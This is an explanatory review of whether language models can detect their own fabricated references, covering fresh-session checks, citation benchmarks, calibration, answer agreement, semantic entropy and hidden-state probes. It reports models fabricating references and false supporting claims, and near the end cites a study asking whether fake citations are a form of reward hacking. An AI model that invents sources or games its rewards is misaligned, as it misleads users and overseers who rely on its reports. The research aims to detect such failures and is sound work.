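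The researchers then asked the same model about each false claim on its own, in a new session. ChatGPT identified 67% of its false claims as wrong and GPT-4 identified 87%. In most cases, the models could reject a claim when asked about it separately, even though they had produced it to support an answer they had already given.

The error rates don't show how often models err in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that a model can hardly answer correctly in its first word. Applying the findings to references is also an analogy. Arithmetic can expose a false factor but not a fabricated reference, and the study tested claims within one answer, whereas Schwartz asked follow-up questions. Still, earlier text constrains later text in both cases, which is a good reason to ask in a new session whether a reference exists.

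The two models are long out of date, and the newer tests of reference checking do not repeat the comparison. Kim and colleagues sent each reference as a single message with nothing before it, and other 2026 benchmarks also present references outside the conversation that produced them. These tests measure how well current models do in the more favourable setting, but not how much worse the same models would do inside the original conversation.

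### Closed-book tests on current models

Several benchmarks of citation checkers appeared in 2026, but few of them isolate what a model can do from its weights alone. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asked thirteen models to judge 50 valid and 50 invalid references with web search switched on, and the models averaged 38% accuracy. Guessing would score about 50%, so a result this far below it suggests something odd about the sample or the scoring, and the 38% is not a reliable measure of what the models know.

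*CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) did include a baseline without search. The dataset began as 982 real physics references. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, corrupted some details in 300 of them and rewrote another 326 into papers that do not exist. The tested models had to sort references into exact, slightly wrong and fabricated. The paper reports F1 scores, which combine the share of fabricated references a model catches with the share of its flags that are right, but it does not give separate hit and false-alarm rates.

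Without search, the F1 scores for fabricated references were 79.8 for GPT-5.4, 82.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 63.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A program that labeled every reference fabricated would score about 50. With search, the scores rose to 83.9, 91.6 and 90.0. Showing the models 27 worked examples without search also helped, raising GPT-5.4 to 84.3, slightly above its score with search and no examples. Examples add no knowledge of the literature, so the model's errors came partly from a poorly set threshold for calling a reference fabricated.

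The cleanest hit and false-alarm rates come from a supplementary test by Kim and colleagues, using references that ChatGPT had produced. Walters and Wilder had asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write 84 short literature reviews on 42 topics across the humanities and sciences, and checked all 636 references by hand. Kim and colleagues kept the journal articles, including 172 real references and 139 fabricated ones. Every real article was old enough to be in the training data of the four models they tested.

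The table below converts their hit and false-alarm rates into the share of references each model let through. The last two columns assume an even chance, as in the earlier example.

| Model | Real references approved | Invented references approved | Chance of being real after approval | Chance of being invented after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.1% | 65.5% | 60% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.2% | 3.9% | 96% | 94% |
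| GPT-5.1 | 71.5% | 3.6% | 95% | 77% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.0% | 0% | 100% | 54% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash behaves almost the same as the invented model at the start of this section, and its approval is equally weak evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6's approvals and flags are both strong evidence. Qwen3-235B approved no invented references, but it did this by rejecting 86% of the real ones too, so its flags are almost no evidence of fabrication. A user who sees only one answer cannot tell which of these models gave it.

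The good results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 have two limitations. The fabricated references came from models from 2022 and 2023, and later models may produce more convincing ones. None of the four models was judging its own output, as a chatbot does when someone asks it about a reference it has just supplied.

The main collection comes closer to that situation for GPT-5.1. It contains 90 faulty references written by language models, nearly all by GPT-5.1, which the researchers had asked for plausible but fictional entries. In fresh sessions, GPT-5.1 caught 65.6% of these, compared with 84.6% of the references that the researchers had made by altering real entries. It also wrongly flagged 41.1% of all the real references, so its approval would raise a reference's chance of being real from 50% to only about 63%.

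The references GPT-5.1 invented are probably harder to catch in general, not only for GPT-5.1, because an invented reference has none of the mismatches that come from editing a real one. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 did not write these entries, and they too caught fewer of them (73.0% and 72.2%) than of the altered entries (86.6% and 93.7%). DeepSeek-V3.2's drop was slightly larger than GPT-5.1's. The test also differs from ordinary use because GPT-5.1 was asked to invent references. References that a model fabricates while trying to help may have different weaknesses.

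Models asked to invent references sometimes produce real ones. A later audit found that 23 of the 113 model-written entries in this collection were real papers, even though the researchers had filtered out close matches to the literature. GPT-5.1 flagged 10 of those 23 as hallucinated.

A flag is also less informative for recent work. On real papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose to 75.9%. Its training data ends in September 2024, and it can't easily distinguish a real paper missing from that data from a fabricated one.

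### Whether stated confidence helps

Asking a model how sure it is that a reference exists might make its "yes" better evidence, if confident yeses were right more often than hesitant ones. The idea that a model can estimate whether its own answers are correct owes much to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 Anthropic study by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues. They had a model answer a question, put the question and the proposed answer into a new prompt, and asked whether the answer was true or false. P(True) is the probability that the model assigned to "true".

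On trivia, arithmetic and programming problems, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones, and larger models did better. The probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that answers rated at 80% were right about 80% of the time, only when the prompt included worked examples. Showing the model several of its other attempts at the same question improved its judgement further.

Asking a model whether a reference exists applies Kadavath and colleagues' method to references, with the share of yes answers that Agrawal and colleagues counted used in place of the probability. The list version of Agrawal and colleagues' question loosely resembles showing a model its other attempts. But Kadavath and colleagues worked mainly with models trained only to continue text, and on questions where a wrong answer often conflicts with other things the model has learned. An invented paper on a narrow topic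 may not conflict with anything the model has learned.

Modern chatbots usually give their confidence as a number in the text, which is not the same as P(True). Kim and colleagues asked for such a number with every verdict, sorted the verdicts into ten bands of confidence, and took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band. They then averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more verdicts. A model that claims 95% confidence and is right 60% of the time has a gap of 0.35.

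The average gap was 0.041 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.052 for Claude Opus 4.7, which is very good. It was 0.190 for GPT-5.1, 0.297 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.316 for DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B had a median confidence of 0.95 whether they were right or wrong, and their average confidence in right and wrong verdicts differed by less than 0.01. Discarding their less confident verdicts would therefore help almost not at all.

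A small calibration gap does not by itself make a model's stated confidence useful for sorting references. A model that is right 90% of the time and always claims 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot be used to identify the 10% it gets wrong. The calibration figures also cover all fourteen kinds of fault, so they apply to confidence that every detail of an entry is accurate, which is a stricter claim than saying the work exists.

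## Agreement between repeated answers

Simple probability shows when a match between separate answers to the author question is good evidence that a work exists and when it is almost worthless.

### The chance that two answers match

Each time someone asks in a new session who wrote a work, the model in effect draws one author list from all the lists it could produce. If these lists have probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, two sessions both produce the first list with probability p₁², both produce the second with probability p₂², and so on. The chance that the two answers match is therefore p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …, which is close to 1 when one list has nearly all the probability and close to 0 when the probability is spread over many lists.

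If a model met a real book often enough in training to name its authors correctly 90% of the time, two answers match with a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If the model is equally likely to give any of twenty author lists for an invented paper, two answers match with a probability of 20 × 0.05², or 0.05. But if an invented title is so close to a famous book's title that the model names the famous book's authors 80% of the time, two answers match with a probability of at least 0.64, which is much closer to the figure for the real book than to the figure for the other invention.

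The table gives the chances for three answers per title, the number used in the 2023 study. It assumes that any remaining probability is spread across too many different answers to produce a match.

| Title | Two answers match | All three match | No two match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real book the model recalls | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Invented title, twenty plausible author lists | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.86 |
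| Invented title close to a famous book | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.10 |

The model is about 290 times as likely to give three identical lists for the real book as for the invented book with twenty plausible lists, but only 1.4 times as likely to do so for the real book as for the title close to a famous book. If only 5% of a model's fabricated titles were close to famous books, and the rest had twenty plausible lists each, more than nine in ten of the fabricated titles that got three identical lists would be close to famous books.

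Asking more often does not solve this problem. Extra sessions make the estimate of the match probability more precise, but the probability is still 0.64 for the title that resembles a famous book's title.

At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely next word, so its answers agree on almost any title, and comparing them can't distinguish real references from fabricated ones.

### Invented titles with an obvious author

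Agrawal and colleagues found this failure in GPT-4's answers. GPT-4 had invented the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making", and in all three sessions it gave the authors as Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote the real textbook "Introduction to Operations Research". For another invented title, "Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization", GPT-4 named John Tukey in two of the three sessions. Tukey wrote the classic "Exploratory Data Analysis".

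Hillier and Lieberman are a sensible guess for a book with that title. The agreement between sessions reflects an association the model learned between certain title words and certain names. It gives no information about whether Hillier and Lieberman wrote this particular book.

Resembling a real title is not enough to cause the failure. The researchers published a sample of 30 fabricated GPT-4 titles and listed a similar real title for 13 of them. Of those 13, 11 had an agreement score of zero. One was "Quantum Computing: A Primer for Understanding and Implementation", which resembles the real "A Primer on Quantum Computing". The model probably also has to link the real title strongly to particular people. The one fabricated title with a perfect score, "Enterprise Modeling: Tackling Business Challenges with the 4EM Approach", names a specific method that GPT-4 may associate with only a few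 authors.

A fabricated title can score high without resembling a real one. "Digital Decisions: The Intersection of e-Government and American Federalism" scored 0.78, although the researchers found no real title close to it. It might be enough that the model associates the subject with one prominent scholar.

Old phantom references could also pass the check, because a model may have memorised them. Elsevier's made-up Van der Geer paper, for example, appears in hundreds of reference lists with the same author names, and a model that had memorised it would probably give those names every time.

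### Real works with inconsistent authors

The check can also make a real reference look fabricated, as it did for the real titles whose authors ChatGPT could not name consistently. GPT-4's sample had two such titles with a score of zero, "Concurrent Separation Logic for Pipelined Parallelization" and "High-Level Synthesis for Real-time Digital Signal Processing". A model's guesses about who wrote such a work vary just as they do for a fabricated one, so the two cases can't be told apart from the answers.

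Partial recall is easier to detect. Suppose a model always recalls the first of four authors and invents the other three, the pattern that Topaz and colleagues typically saw in wrong author lists. Its lists would overlap by about 25%, a higher score than 27 of GPT-4's 30 sampled fabricated titles received. Comparing only first authors would give such a paper a perfect score, but it would probably also let through more titles like the one on data analysis, since a single obvious name would be enough.

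Agrawal and colleagues argue that in many applications, accepting a fabricated reference is worse than flagging a real one. On that view, accepting the invented operations research book is a more serious error than flagging the real paper on separation logic, because a reader can look up a flagged paper but may never question an accepted one.

### Comparing whole passages

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, applied agreement to longer text. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about individual people, and then generated 20 more from each prompt at temperature 1. They scored each sentence of the original passage by how well the 20 new passages supported it. In the most accurate version, a model read each new passage separately and answered yes or no to whether it supported the sentence. The sentence's score was essentially the share of "no" answers.

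The researchers labeled 1,908 sentences by hand and judged that 73% contained something false. They scored each method by the area under its precision-recall curve, where random guessing scores 73.0 out of 100, the share of false sentences. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4, and the best method based on GPT-3's own word probabilities scored 87.5.

A harder test was to find the entirely false sentences in passages that were not entirely false. SelfCheckGPT scored 53.2, compared with 29.7 for guessing. When the researchers replaced the 20 samples with the first paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article, the score rose to 65.3. For biographies, as for references, checking against a reliable source worked better than checking whether the model's answers agreed.

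They also found that four samples worked nearly as well as 20 for ranking whole passages (a correlation of 0.76 with human ratings, against 0.78), so using only three sessions probably did not seriously weaken the 2023 study's author-agreement check. Weaker models, including an older version of GPT-3, could not reliably judge whether one text supported another. This makes it more plausible that Llama 2 7B's author-agreement scores were nearly useless partly because the model compared its own author lists poorly.

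SelfCheckGPT is awkward to apply directly to references. Someone could request the same reading list 20 times and see which papers come back, but a real paper may be missing from a list because the model listed other real papers instead. Asking about one fixed title avoids this problem. SelfCheckGPT would be more useful for checking a description of a paper. If a model summarized the same title 20 times, the summaries might agree on the paper's method and findings even when the model couldn't reproduce the authors' names. Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on biographies, so how well this would work for papers is unknown.

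### Measuring differences in meaning

Semantic entropy is a single number that measures how much the answers disagree in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question and grouped those that meant the same thing, which they defined as each answer implying the other. The entropy is −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …), where the p's are the probabilities of the groups. In the simplest version, each p is the share of the ten answers in that group.

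If all ten answers name the same authors, the entropy is 0. If nine agree, it is about 0.33. If eight agree and the other two match neither them nor each other, it is about 0.64, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. Entropy ranks these cases in the same order as the sum of squares. An invented title would have an entropy of 0 if all ten answers named Hillier and Lieberman, just like a perfectly recalled book.

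Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUC of 0.790 across five sets of questions and six models. The average was 0.691 for the entropy of the exact wording, which treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers, and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true. The questions covered trivia, biomedicine and simple arithmetic, and none concerned references.

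For references, grouping by meaning would treat "D. Knuth" and "Donald E. Knuth" as the same author, as the 2023 study's comparison prompt already did. However, grouping gives no partial credit for similar answers. A list of four authors implies that the first wrote the paper, but the first name alone does not imply the other three, so a full list and a shortened one would probably land in separate groups. Farquhar and colleagues report a similar false alarm, in which their method treated a full date and the bare year as different answers about when a television service was launched. The overlap score suits author lists better because it gives partial credit in such cases.

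For longer text, Farquhar and colleagues broke biographies written by GPT-4 into individual claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. The author-agreement check works in much the same way, but it tests a single claim, that the work exists.

Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for what they call confabulations, which are wrong and arbitrary answers that may change when the model is rerun. They say it does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception. Most made-up author lists are confabulations in this sense, but Hillier and Lieberman's supposed second book is not.

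### Errors that repeat every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often models repeat the same wrong answer. They took trivia and science questions that a model had answered wrongly and sampled 15 more answers to each at temperature 0.5. They counted an error as self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion weights, inconsistent errors were much rarer in larger models, while self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common.

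Agreement could therefore become less useful as models improve. If a small model makes 20 inconsistent and 5 self-consistent errors per 100 questions, and a larger model makes 10 and 5, the larger model is more accurate, but the share of errors that agreement cannot catch rises from 20% to 33%. References may be less prone to this than trivia, because an author list can be wrong in many more ways than a one-word answer. The temperature of 0.5 also makes answers more uniform than the temperature of 1 used in the 2023 study.

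Tan and colleagues then tested four models on detecting the two kinds of error separately. Semantic entropy had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low AUCs on self-consistent errors follow almost from the definition, because if every wrong answer in the set has no spread, a right answer can at best tie with it, and the AUC can hardly exceed 0.5.

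Asking the model whether its answer is true gives a more informative result, because the definition of self-consistent errors doesn't determine it. This question had AUCs of 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent errors, down from 0.67 to 0.85 on inconsistent ones, so it kept some value where agreement had none. This is a reason to ask the model whether a reference exists as well as who wrote it, even though combining the two questions gained little on average in the 2023 study. The gain might be concentrated in titles like the one for which the model named Hillier and Lieberman.

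### References that recur when the request is repeated

Agreement can also mean that the same reference appears again when someone repeats the original request. Xu and colleagues measured this with a stability score, which is 1 minus the number of different titles divided by the total number of citations. Ten citations with four different titles would score 0.6. Valid citations averaged up to 0.58, depending on the model, and invented ones up to 0.23. Invented titles therefore recur sometimes, but much less often than real ones.

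Naser filtered references by how often a model repeated them. Ten models from seven developers listed papers on about a hundred topics in structural engineering, biomedicine, climate science and AI, and each model answered each prompt three times. Naser counted a reference as matching a real record if it scored at least 80 on the audit's 100-point scale. Of the references that a model gave in only one of the three runs, 28.6% matched a real record, compared with 88.9% of those it gave in two or three runs.

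This filter also discards real papers. Suppose a model can correctly cite a real paper but lists it in only one run in five, because it can cite other suitable papers too. The paper has a 49% chance of appearing in at least one of three runs, but only a 10% chance of appearing in two or more. So when the model does list the paper, the filter discards it about four times in five.

The papers that recur across repeated answers are likely to be famous ones. Even before filtering, the real papers in the audit had median citation counts of 359 to 1,133, depending on the model, compared with medians of 50 to 100 for their fields. A researcher who uses recurrence to clean a reading list would probably be left with works they could have found in a textbook.

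### References that several models produce

Naser also compared titles across models. Of the titles that only one model gave, 16.5% matched a real record, compared with 87.4% of those given by two models and 95.6% of those given by three or more. Elsewhere Naser reports 91.8% for three models, 92.1% for four and 97% for five or more. The two sets of figures are compatible if 91.8% refers to exactly three models, although Naser describes the filter as requiring at least three.

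The audit's design probably makes agreement look better than it is. Some prompts asked models to recall papers freely, but others supplied a list of candidate papers and asked the model to choose five. The totals evidently include both kinds of prompt, since the audit classed only 41.7% of references as hallucinated overall, compared with 74.1% when models recalled recent work and 55.0% when they recalled foundational work. If the agreement figures also include both kinds, some titles recurred across runs and models because they were in the prompt.

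The other feature is the strict cut-off of 80. Of the references the audit counted as hallucinated, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79, and Naser considers these likely to be real papers that narrowly missed confirmation. A slightly garbled title is less likely to reach 80 and less likely to match another model's version of the same title. Part of the jump from 16.5% to 95.6% therefore reflects how exactly the models recalled a title rather than whether the work exists.

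There is still good reason to expect agreement between models to be stronger evidence than agreement within one. If two models give the same possible answers with probabilities p₁, p₂, … and q₁, q₂, …, the chance that they match is p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …. An invention that one model often repeats has a high p but probably a low q, so the product is small. Tan and colleagues found support for this when they tested models on trivia and science questions. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But this counts an error as shared only if both models make it consistently, and the larger model presumably answered many of the questions correctly.

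The protection disappears when both models learned the same association from similar text. If one model names Hillier and Lieberman 80% of the time and another does so 70% of the time, their answers match at least 56% of the time. Any model trained on a lot of text about operations research is likely to make that guess, whichever company built it.

Models do share errors in other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions they had both missed. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed. Those questions made up about 22% of the test. Pairs of accurate models tended to agree on errors more than pairs of weak ones, so cross-checking with the best models may also mean using models that make the same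 mistakes.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) offers weaker evidence. On 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, and the paper suggests overlapping training data as one cause. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, so even unrelated forecasts would have correlated errors. For example, if all three models always answered 50%, their errors would have a correlation of 1.

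When generating references, models seem to have rarely copied shared mistakes so far. Topaz and colleagues found that models rarely reproduced any part of the fabricated references already circulating in the biomedical literature, and usually generated different ones. This could change as more papers with invented references enter the training data of later models. Two models that had learned the same invented reference would agree on its title and authors, and comparing answers across more sessions or developers would not reveal the error.

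Changing the question may help more than adding another model. *SAC3* (2023) combines rephrased questions with a second model, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time it is asked in the same words. Instead of asking who wrote a book, one could ask which books Hillier and Lieberman wrote together. The real textbook should come up in most sessions and the invented one rarely or never.

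## Detecting fabrication from hidden states

Unlike the checks described so far, which use only the text a model outputs, a probe uses the numbers the model computes while processing that text. Building one requires access to the model's weights, so researchers have tested probes for invented references on models with public weights, not on the commercial chatbots that most people ask for sources.

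### Training and testing a probe

A model computes a hidden state for every token at every layer. Qwen3-1.7B, one of Alibaba's smaller models, has 28 layers, and each of its hidden states is a list of 2,048 numbers.

To train a probe, researchers have a model generate references, look each one up to label it real or fabricated, and record the hidden states at one layer. The probe is usually a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum z into a probability of fabrication, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training adjusts the weights and constant to give fabricated references high probabilities and real ones low probabilities. For example, if a hidden state had only two numbers, 2 and −1, and the probe had weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1, the sum would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the probability 0.82. With the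 same probe, a state of 0 and 1 would give a sum of −0.5 and a probability of 0.38.

The researchers then score references they left out of training and calculate the AUC, as for any other self-check. They often train one probe per layer and report the best result. Choosing the best of dozens of results on the same test data slightly overstates how well the probe works.

A simple probe is easier to interpret than a complex one. As *Grounding Probes* (2026) explains, a linear probe like this can recover only what the hidden states already encode in a simple form, whereas a probe with several layers might work out the answer itself. The simpler probe also seems to lose little accuracy. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, compared logistic regression with twelve more complex designs on three models of about 7 billion weights. Logistic regression matched or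 beat them all, with an AUC of 0.952 on paired examples.

A probe has thousands of weights, so it can pick up any feature of the training examples that correlates with fabrication, such as the topic. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the share of correct titles ranged from near 0% on some topics to over 90% on others. Suppose half the topics in a dataset have 90% real references and the other half have 10%. A probe that detected only the topic would have an AUC of 0.90 on new references from the same topics, but it would do no better than guessing on topics that were not in its training data.

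Researchers therefore put all the references on a given topic in either the training set or the test set. They also keep together all the references generated for a given question, because a model that answers one question several times may cite the same work each time, and a random split would put copies of that citation in both sets.

### What the text alone gives away

Even with a split by topic, a probe can still rely on a reference's wording, because the model computes its hidden states from the text. Naser's classifier reached an AUC of 0.876 from the wording alone. To show that the model's computations add something, a probe must therefore have a higher AUC than a text-only classifier trained on the same references.

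Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) show in *PARALLAX* how much this control can matter. They tested 22 methods for detecting false answers on six question datasets. In four of the datasets, the prompt contains both a correct and a false answer. On one of these four, a simple measure of how similar the answers' wording was had an AUC of 0.98 without access to the model. A probe that scored 0.98 on that dataset could be detecting only phrasing.

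In the other two collections, the models had answered freely, and the wording-similarity measure did no better than guessing. On one, the best trained probes reached about 0.91. On the other, where models answered from supplied documents, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. Probes can therefore find a signal that the similarity measure misses, but not reliably. A classifier trained on the text of the answers might also have found more than the similarity measure did. Neither collection is about references.

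It also matters when the hidden state is read, because it depends only on its own token and the text before it. The state at the end of the user's request is computed before the model has written any of the reference. The state at the last word of a title reflects the whole title, so a probe that reads it may be detecting the model's response to a strange title, which could be much the same if someone else had written it. In that case, the probe's success would be evidence of separation but not of presence.

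### Probes for each part of a reference

Chen and colleagues produced the most detailed study of probes on references. They asked nine models for lists of 5, 10 or 15 references on 50 computer-science topics, in eight citation styles, which gave 108,000 references. Citation style made no measurable difference to accuracy. The first two references in a list were noticeably more accurate than the later ones.

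They trained their probes on Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights that had the best overall record of the nine. To collect the hidden states, they rewrote each reference with markers around its fields, starting with the title, and fed this text back into the model. They recorded the hidden state of every token in a field and gave it that field's label, right or wrong. They trained on 80% of the topics, tested on the other 20%, and balanced the numbers of right and wrong examples.

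| Field | Correct in lists of 15 | AUC of the probe | Layer with the best AUC (of 64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 13.1% | 0.935 | 46 |
| Title | 40.2% | 0.888 | 64 |
| DOI | 53.5% | about 0.88 | 48 |
| Year | 40.6% | 0.830 | 2 |
| Venue | 38.6% | about 0.82 | 4 |

The title probe is the most relevant to whether a work exists, because a reference with the wrong authors often still points to a real paper. Its AUC of 0.888 is close to the 0.885 that GPT-4 reached in 2023 when Agrawal and colleagues asked it whether each title existed. The results come from different models and titles, so they do not show whether probing works better than asking. Chen and colleagues could have compared the two methods directly by asking Qwen2.5-32B about its own references, but they did not.

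They also did not train a text-only classifier, but the results for different layers give some idea of how one might do. The year probe worked best at layer 2 and declined to 0.790 by layer 62. After two layers, a model has had little chance to combine a year with what it remembers about a paper. The probe there may be learning something simpler that a text-only classifier could also learn, such as that the model is more often wrong when it writes certain years.

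The author probe is more promising. Its AUC rose from 0.892 at layer 8, its weakest layer, to 0.935 at layer 46. We would expect a model to use its later layers to connect a title with the names it has learned, so the rise may reflect real recall. But the rise is only 0.043, the AUC was already high at layer 8, and we don't know how much of that early AUC comes from the wording.

Chen and colleagues ask whether errors can be detected from hidden states before the model outputs anything. Their experiment cannot answer this because all the states come from finished references that the model reads back. It shows that Qwen2.5-32B processes correct and incorrect fields differently when it reads them.

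They then tested each probe on the other four fields. Each probe had an AUC between 0.812 and 0.922 on its own field, but between 0.46 and 0.59 on the others, which is close to guessing. The researchers conclude that the model represents errors in each field separately. If the title probe had found a general signal for fabrication, it should have detected made-up authors too.

Years consist of digits and author lists consist of pieces of names, so their hidden states differ a great deal whether or not they are correct. The probes may fail to transfer between fields simply because weights fitted to names don't work on digits, even if both kinds of state contain a common signal. Probes that had learned only surface cues would also fail to transfer. On Mistral-Small-24B, the probes transferred noticeably better between fields, so the separation is at least partly specific to one model.

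### Changing the neurons that go with errors

A probe can read a property from the hidden states even if the model does not use that property. For example, the states at the end of a title may well reveal the title's length, even if length has no influence on whether the model invents the authors. To find out whether the model uses a property, researchers have to change it in the hidden states and see whether the output changes.

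Chen and colleagues did this with neurons, small units inside each layer. Each neuron adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the hidden state, scaled by how active the neuron is. Qwen2.5-32B has 27,648 neurons in each of its 64 layers, about 1.77 million in total. For every reference, the researchers measured the size of each neuron's contribution relative to the total output of its block of neurons, then averaged this over the tokens of a field.

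They then trained a logistic regression to predict errors from these measurements, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. They repeated this on 20 random halves of the data and kept neurons that were selected in more than 60% of the repeats and for which a larger contribution went with more errors. This left 224 neurons for titles, 78 for authors, 129 for years, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs. When they shuffled the labels, no neuron met both criteria.

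Next, they had the model write new references while they multiplied the activity of the selected neurons by a fixed number. Multiplying by 0 silences a neuron and multiplying by 4 makes its contribution four times as large. These are the results for the title neurons, with the results for silencing equally many random neurons in the last row:

| Change | Titles correct | Authors correct | Years correct |
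|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 76.3% | 17.5% | 48.5% |
| Silenced | 82.8% | 20.2% | 54.5% |
| Halved | 76.5% | 19.4% | 48.0% |
| Doubled | 73.2% | 15.5% | 40.2% |
| Multiplied by 4 | 4.7% | 0.0% | 10.6% |
| Random neurons silenced | 59.9% | 15.3% | 40.8% |

The sample was small, with at most 100 references per condition (five for each of ten topics in two citation styles). The percentages are consistent with 74 correct titles out of 97 at baseline, 82 out of 99 with the title neurons silenced, and 4 out of 85 with them multiplied by four.

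The gain from silencing is therefore about eight titles. If each reference were an independent trial, the difference of 6.5 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 11 points, and a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in four. Comparing the same references across conditions could make the estimate more precise, but drawing them from only ten topics makes it less precise. The 6.2-point gain in author accuracy from silencing the author neurons could also be due to chance. Silencing the year neurons slightly lowered year accuracy, and silencing the venue neurons slightly lowered venue accuracy.

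These percentages can also change a lot for no obvious reason. Multiplying the DOI neurons by four was expected to make references worse, and it did lower DOI accuracy from 54.6% to 38.1%. But it raised title accuracy to 80.4% and venue accuracy from 41.2% to 52.6%.

Chen and colleagues put more weight on the comparison with random neurons, where silencing the title neurons does 22.9 points better. Most of that gap exists because silencing random neurons made the model worse. The relevant comparison for reducing invented references is between the altered model and the original, and there the evidence of improvement is weak. The ten topics were also among the fifty that the researchers used to find the neurons, so the small gain might shrink on new topics.

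The collapse to 4.7% is far too large to be noise, so the title neurons clearly can affect references. But doubling them did very little, and multiplying them by four ruined every field, not just the title. An intervention that strong may simply disrupt the model's recall. The researchers did not test this by multiplying random neurons by four. Nearly all the output still had the required format, so the model had not broken down completely.

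Even a clean result here would not show that the model uses a warning about fabrication. Chen and colleagues describe these neurons as promoting errors. If the neurons carried a warning, silencing them should make the model invent more references, so the small gain, if real, is evidence against this.

### A general truth probe and a citation probe

Researchers have trained many probes to separate true statements from false ones. If invented references triggered the same signal as other falsehoods, such a probe would detect them without being trained on labelled references. Naboulsi (2026) tested this in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, a broader study of how training and prompts affect fabrication.

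The model was Tülu-3-8B, which the Allen Institute for AI built from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Naboulsi first trained a probe on 4,026 true and false statements from the question sets TruthfulQA and SciQ, and used another 502 statements to choose the layer. At layer 14, the probe separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.947.

The test used 2,363 fabricated and 2,224 real citations that Tülu-3-8B had generated in answers to questions about US federal case law, medicine and academic research. Naboulsi fed the model the same prompt and answer again and averaged the hidden states over each citation's tokens. The truth probe had an AUC of 0.434 on these averages, and no layer gave an AUC above 0.528.

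The probe's AUC of 0.434 is best treated as a null result, even though an AUC below 0.5 means that it tended to rank real citations as slightly more false than fabricated ones. When Naboulsi retrained the probe 20 times with shuffled labels, the AUCs on the citations ranged from 0.398 to 0.625, and 30% of them were at least as far from 0.5 as the real probe's.

Naboulsi then trained the same kind of probe on half of the citations and tested it on the other half, with no question appearing in both. This probe had an AUC of 0.886. The hidden states therefore differ between fabricated and real citations, but the probe trained on general truth could not detect the difference. Before running the experiment, Naboulsi had committed to treating such a result as a failure of transfer, not as evidence that the model has no fabrication signal.

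A probe could also succeed by detecting hard questions, on which models fabricate more. Naboulsi tested this by estimating each question's difficulty from how often Llama 3.1 8B, the model before the extra training, gave any citation for it. A probe trained to predict this estimate separated real from fabricated citations with an AUC of only 0.522. On questions about little-cited works and questions with no correct citation, the fabrication probe scored 0.895 and the difficulty probe 0.530.

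The difficulty measure is crude, however. It is based on four answers per question, and Llama 3.1 8B cited anything in only 21% of its answers. The measure may reflect whether a question prompts the model to cite more than how hard the right citation is to recall. Beating it is therefore weak evidence that difficulty plays no part.

The controls did not include a text-only classifier, which could do well here because court cases and journal articles are cited in different formats. If one kind were fabricated more often, a probe could score above 0.5 by recognising that kind, and keeping questions separate would not prevent this. The hidden states also come from the citation's own tokens, so they show how the model processes a citation during or after writing it, but not what information the model had before it started.

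The labels have problems too. Automated database searches agreed with hand labels on only 46% of a checked sample, so a language model with web search rechecked the citations that the searches had not confirmed. Naboulsi validated this model on a sample that only one person had labelled. The model tended to call real works fabricated when its searches worked badly. If that happened more often with obscure works, the probe may have partly learned to detect obscurity.

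Naboulsi had planned to use a model with 70 billion weights but had no budget left to run it, and the available graphics card could hold only a compressed version of the 8B model. This compression, called quantization, rounds each weight to 4 bits, so the hidden states differ slightly from those of the model that generated the answers. Naboulsi concludes that a signal associated with fabrication can be read from the answer's tokens on this model, but explicitly does not claim that the model knows a citation is fake.

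### Scoring names and citations as they are written

A probe that reads each token as the model produces it could flag an invented reference before the user sees the rest of the answer. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues built such probes to detect invented names, dates, quantities and citations in long answers (*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, 2025).

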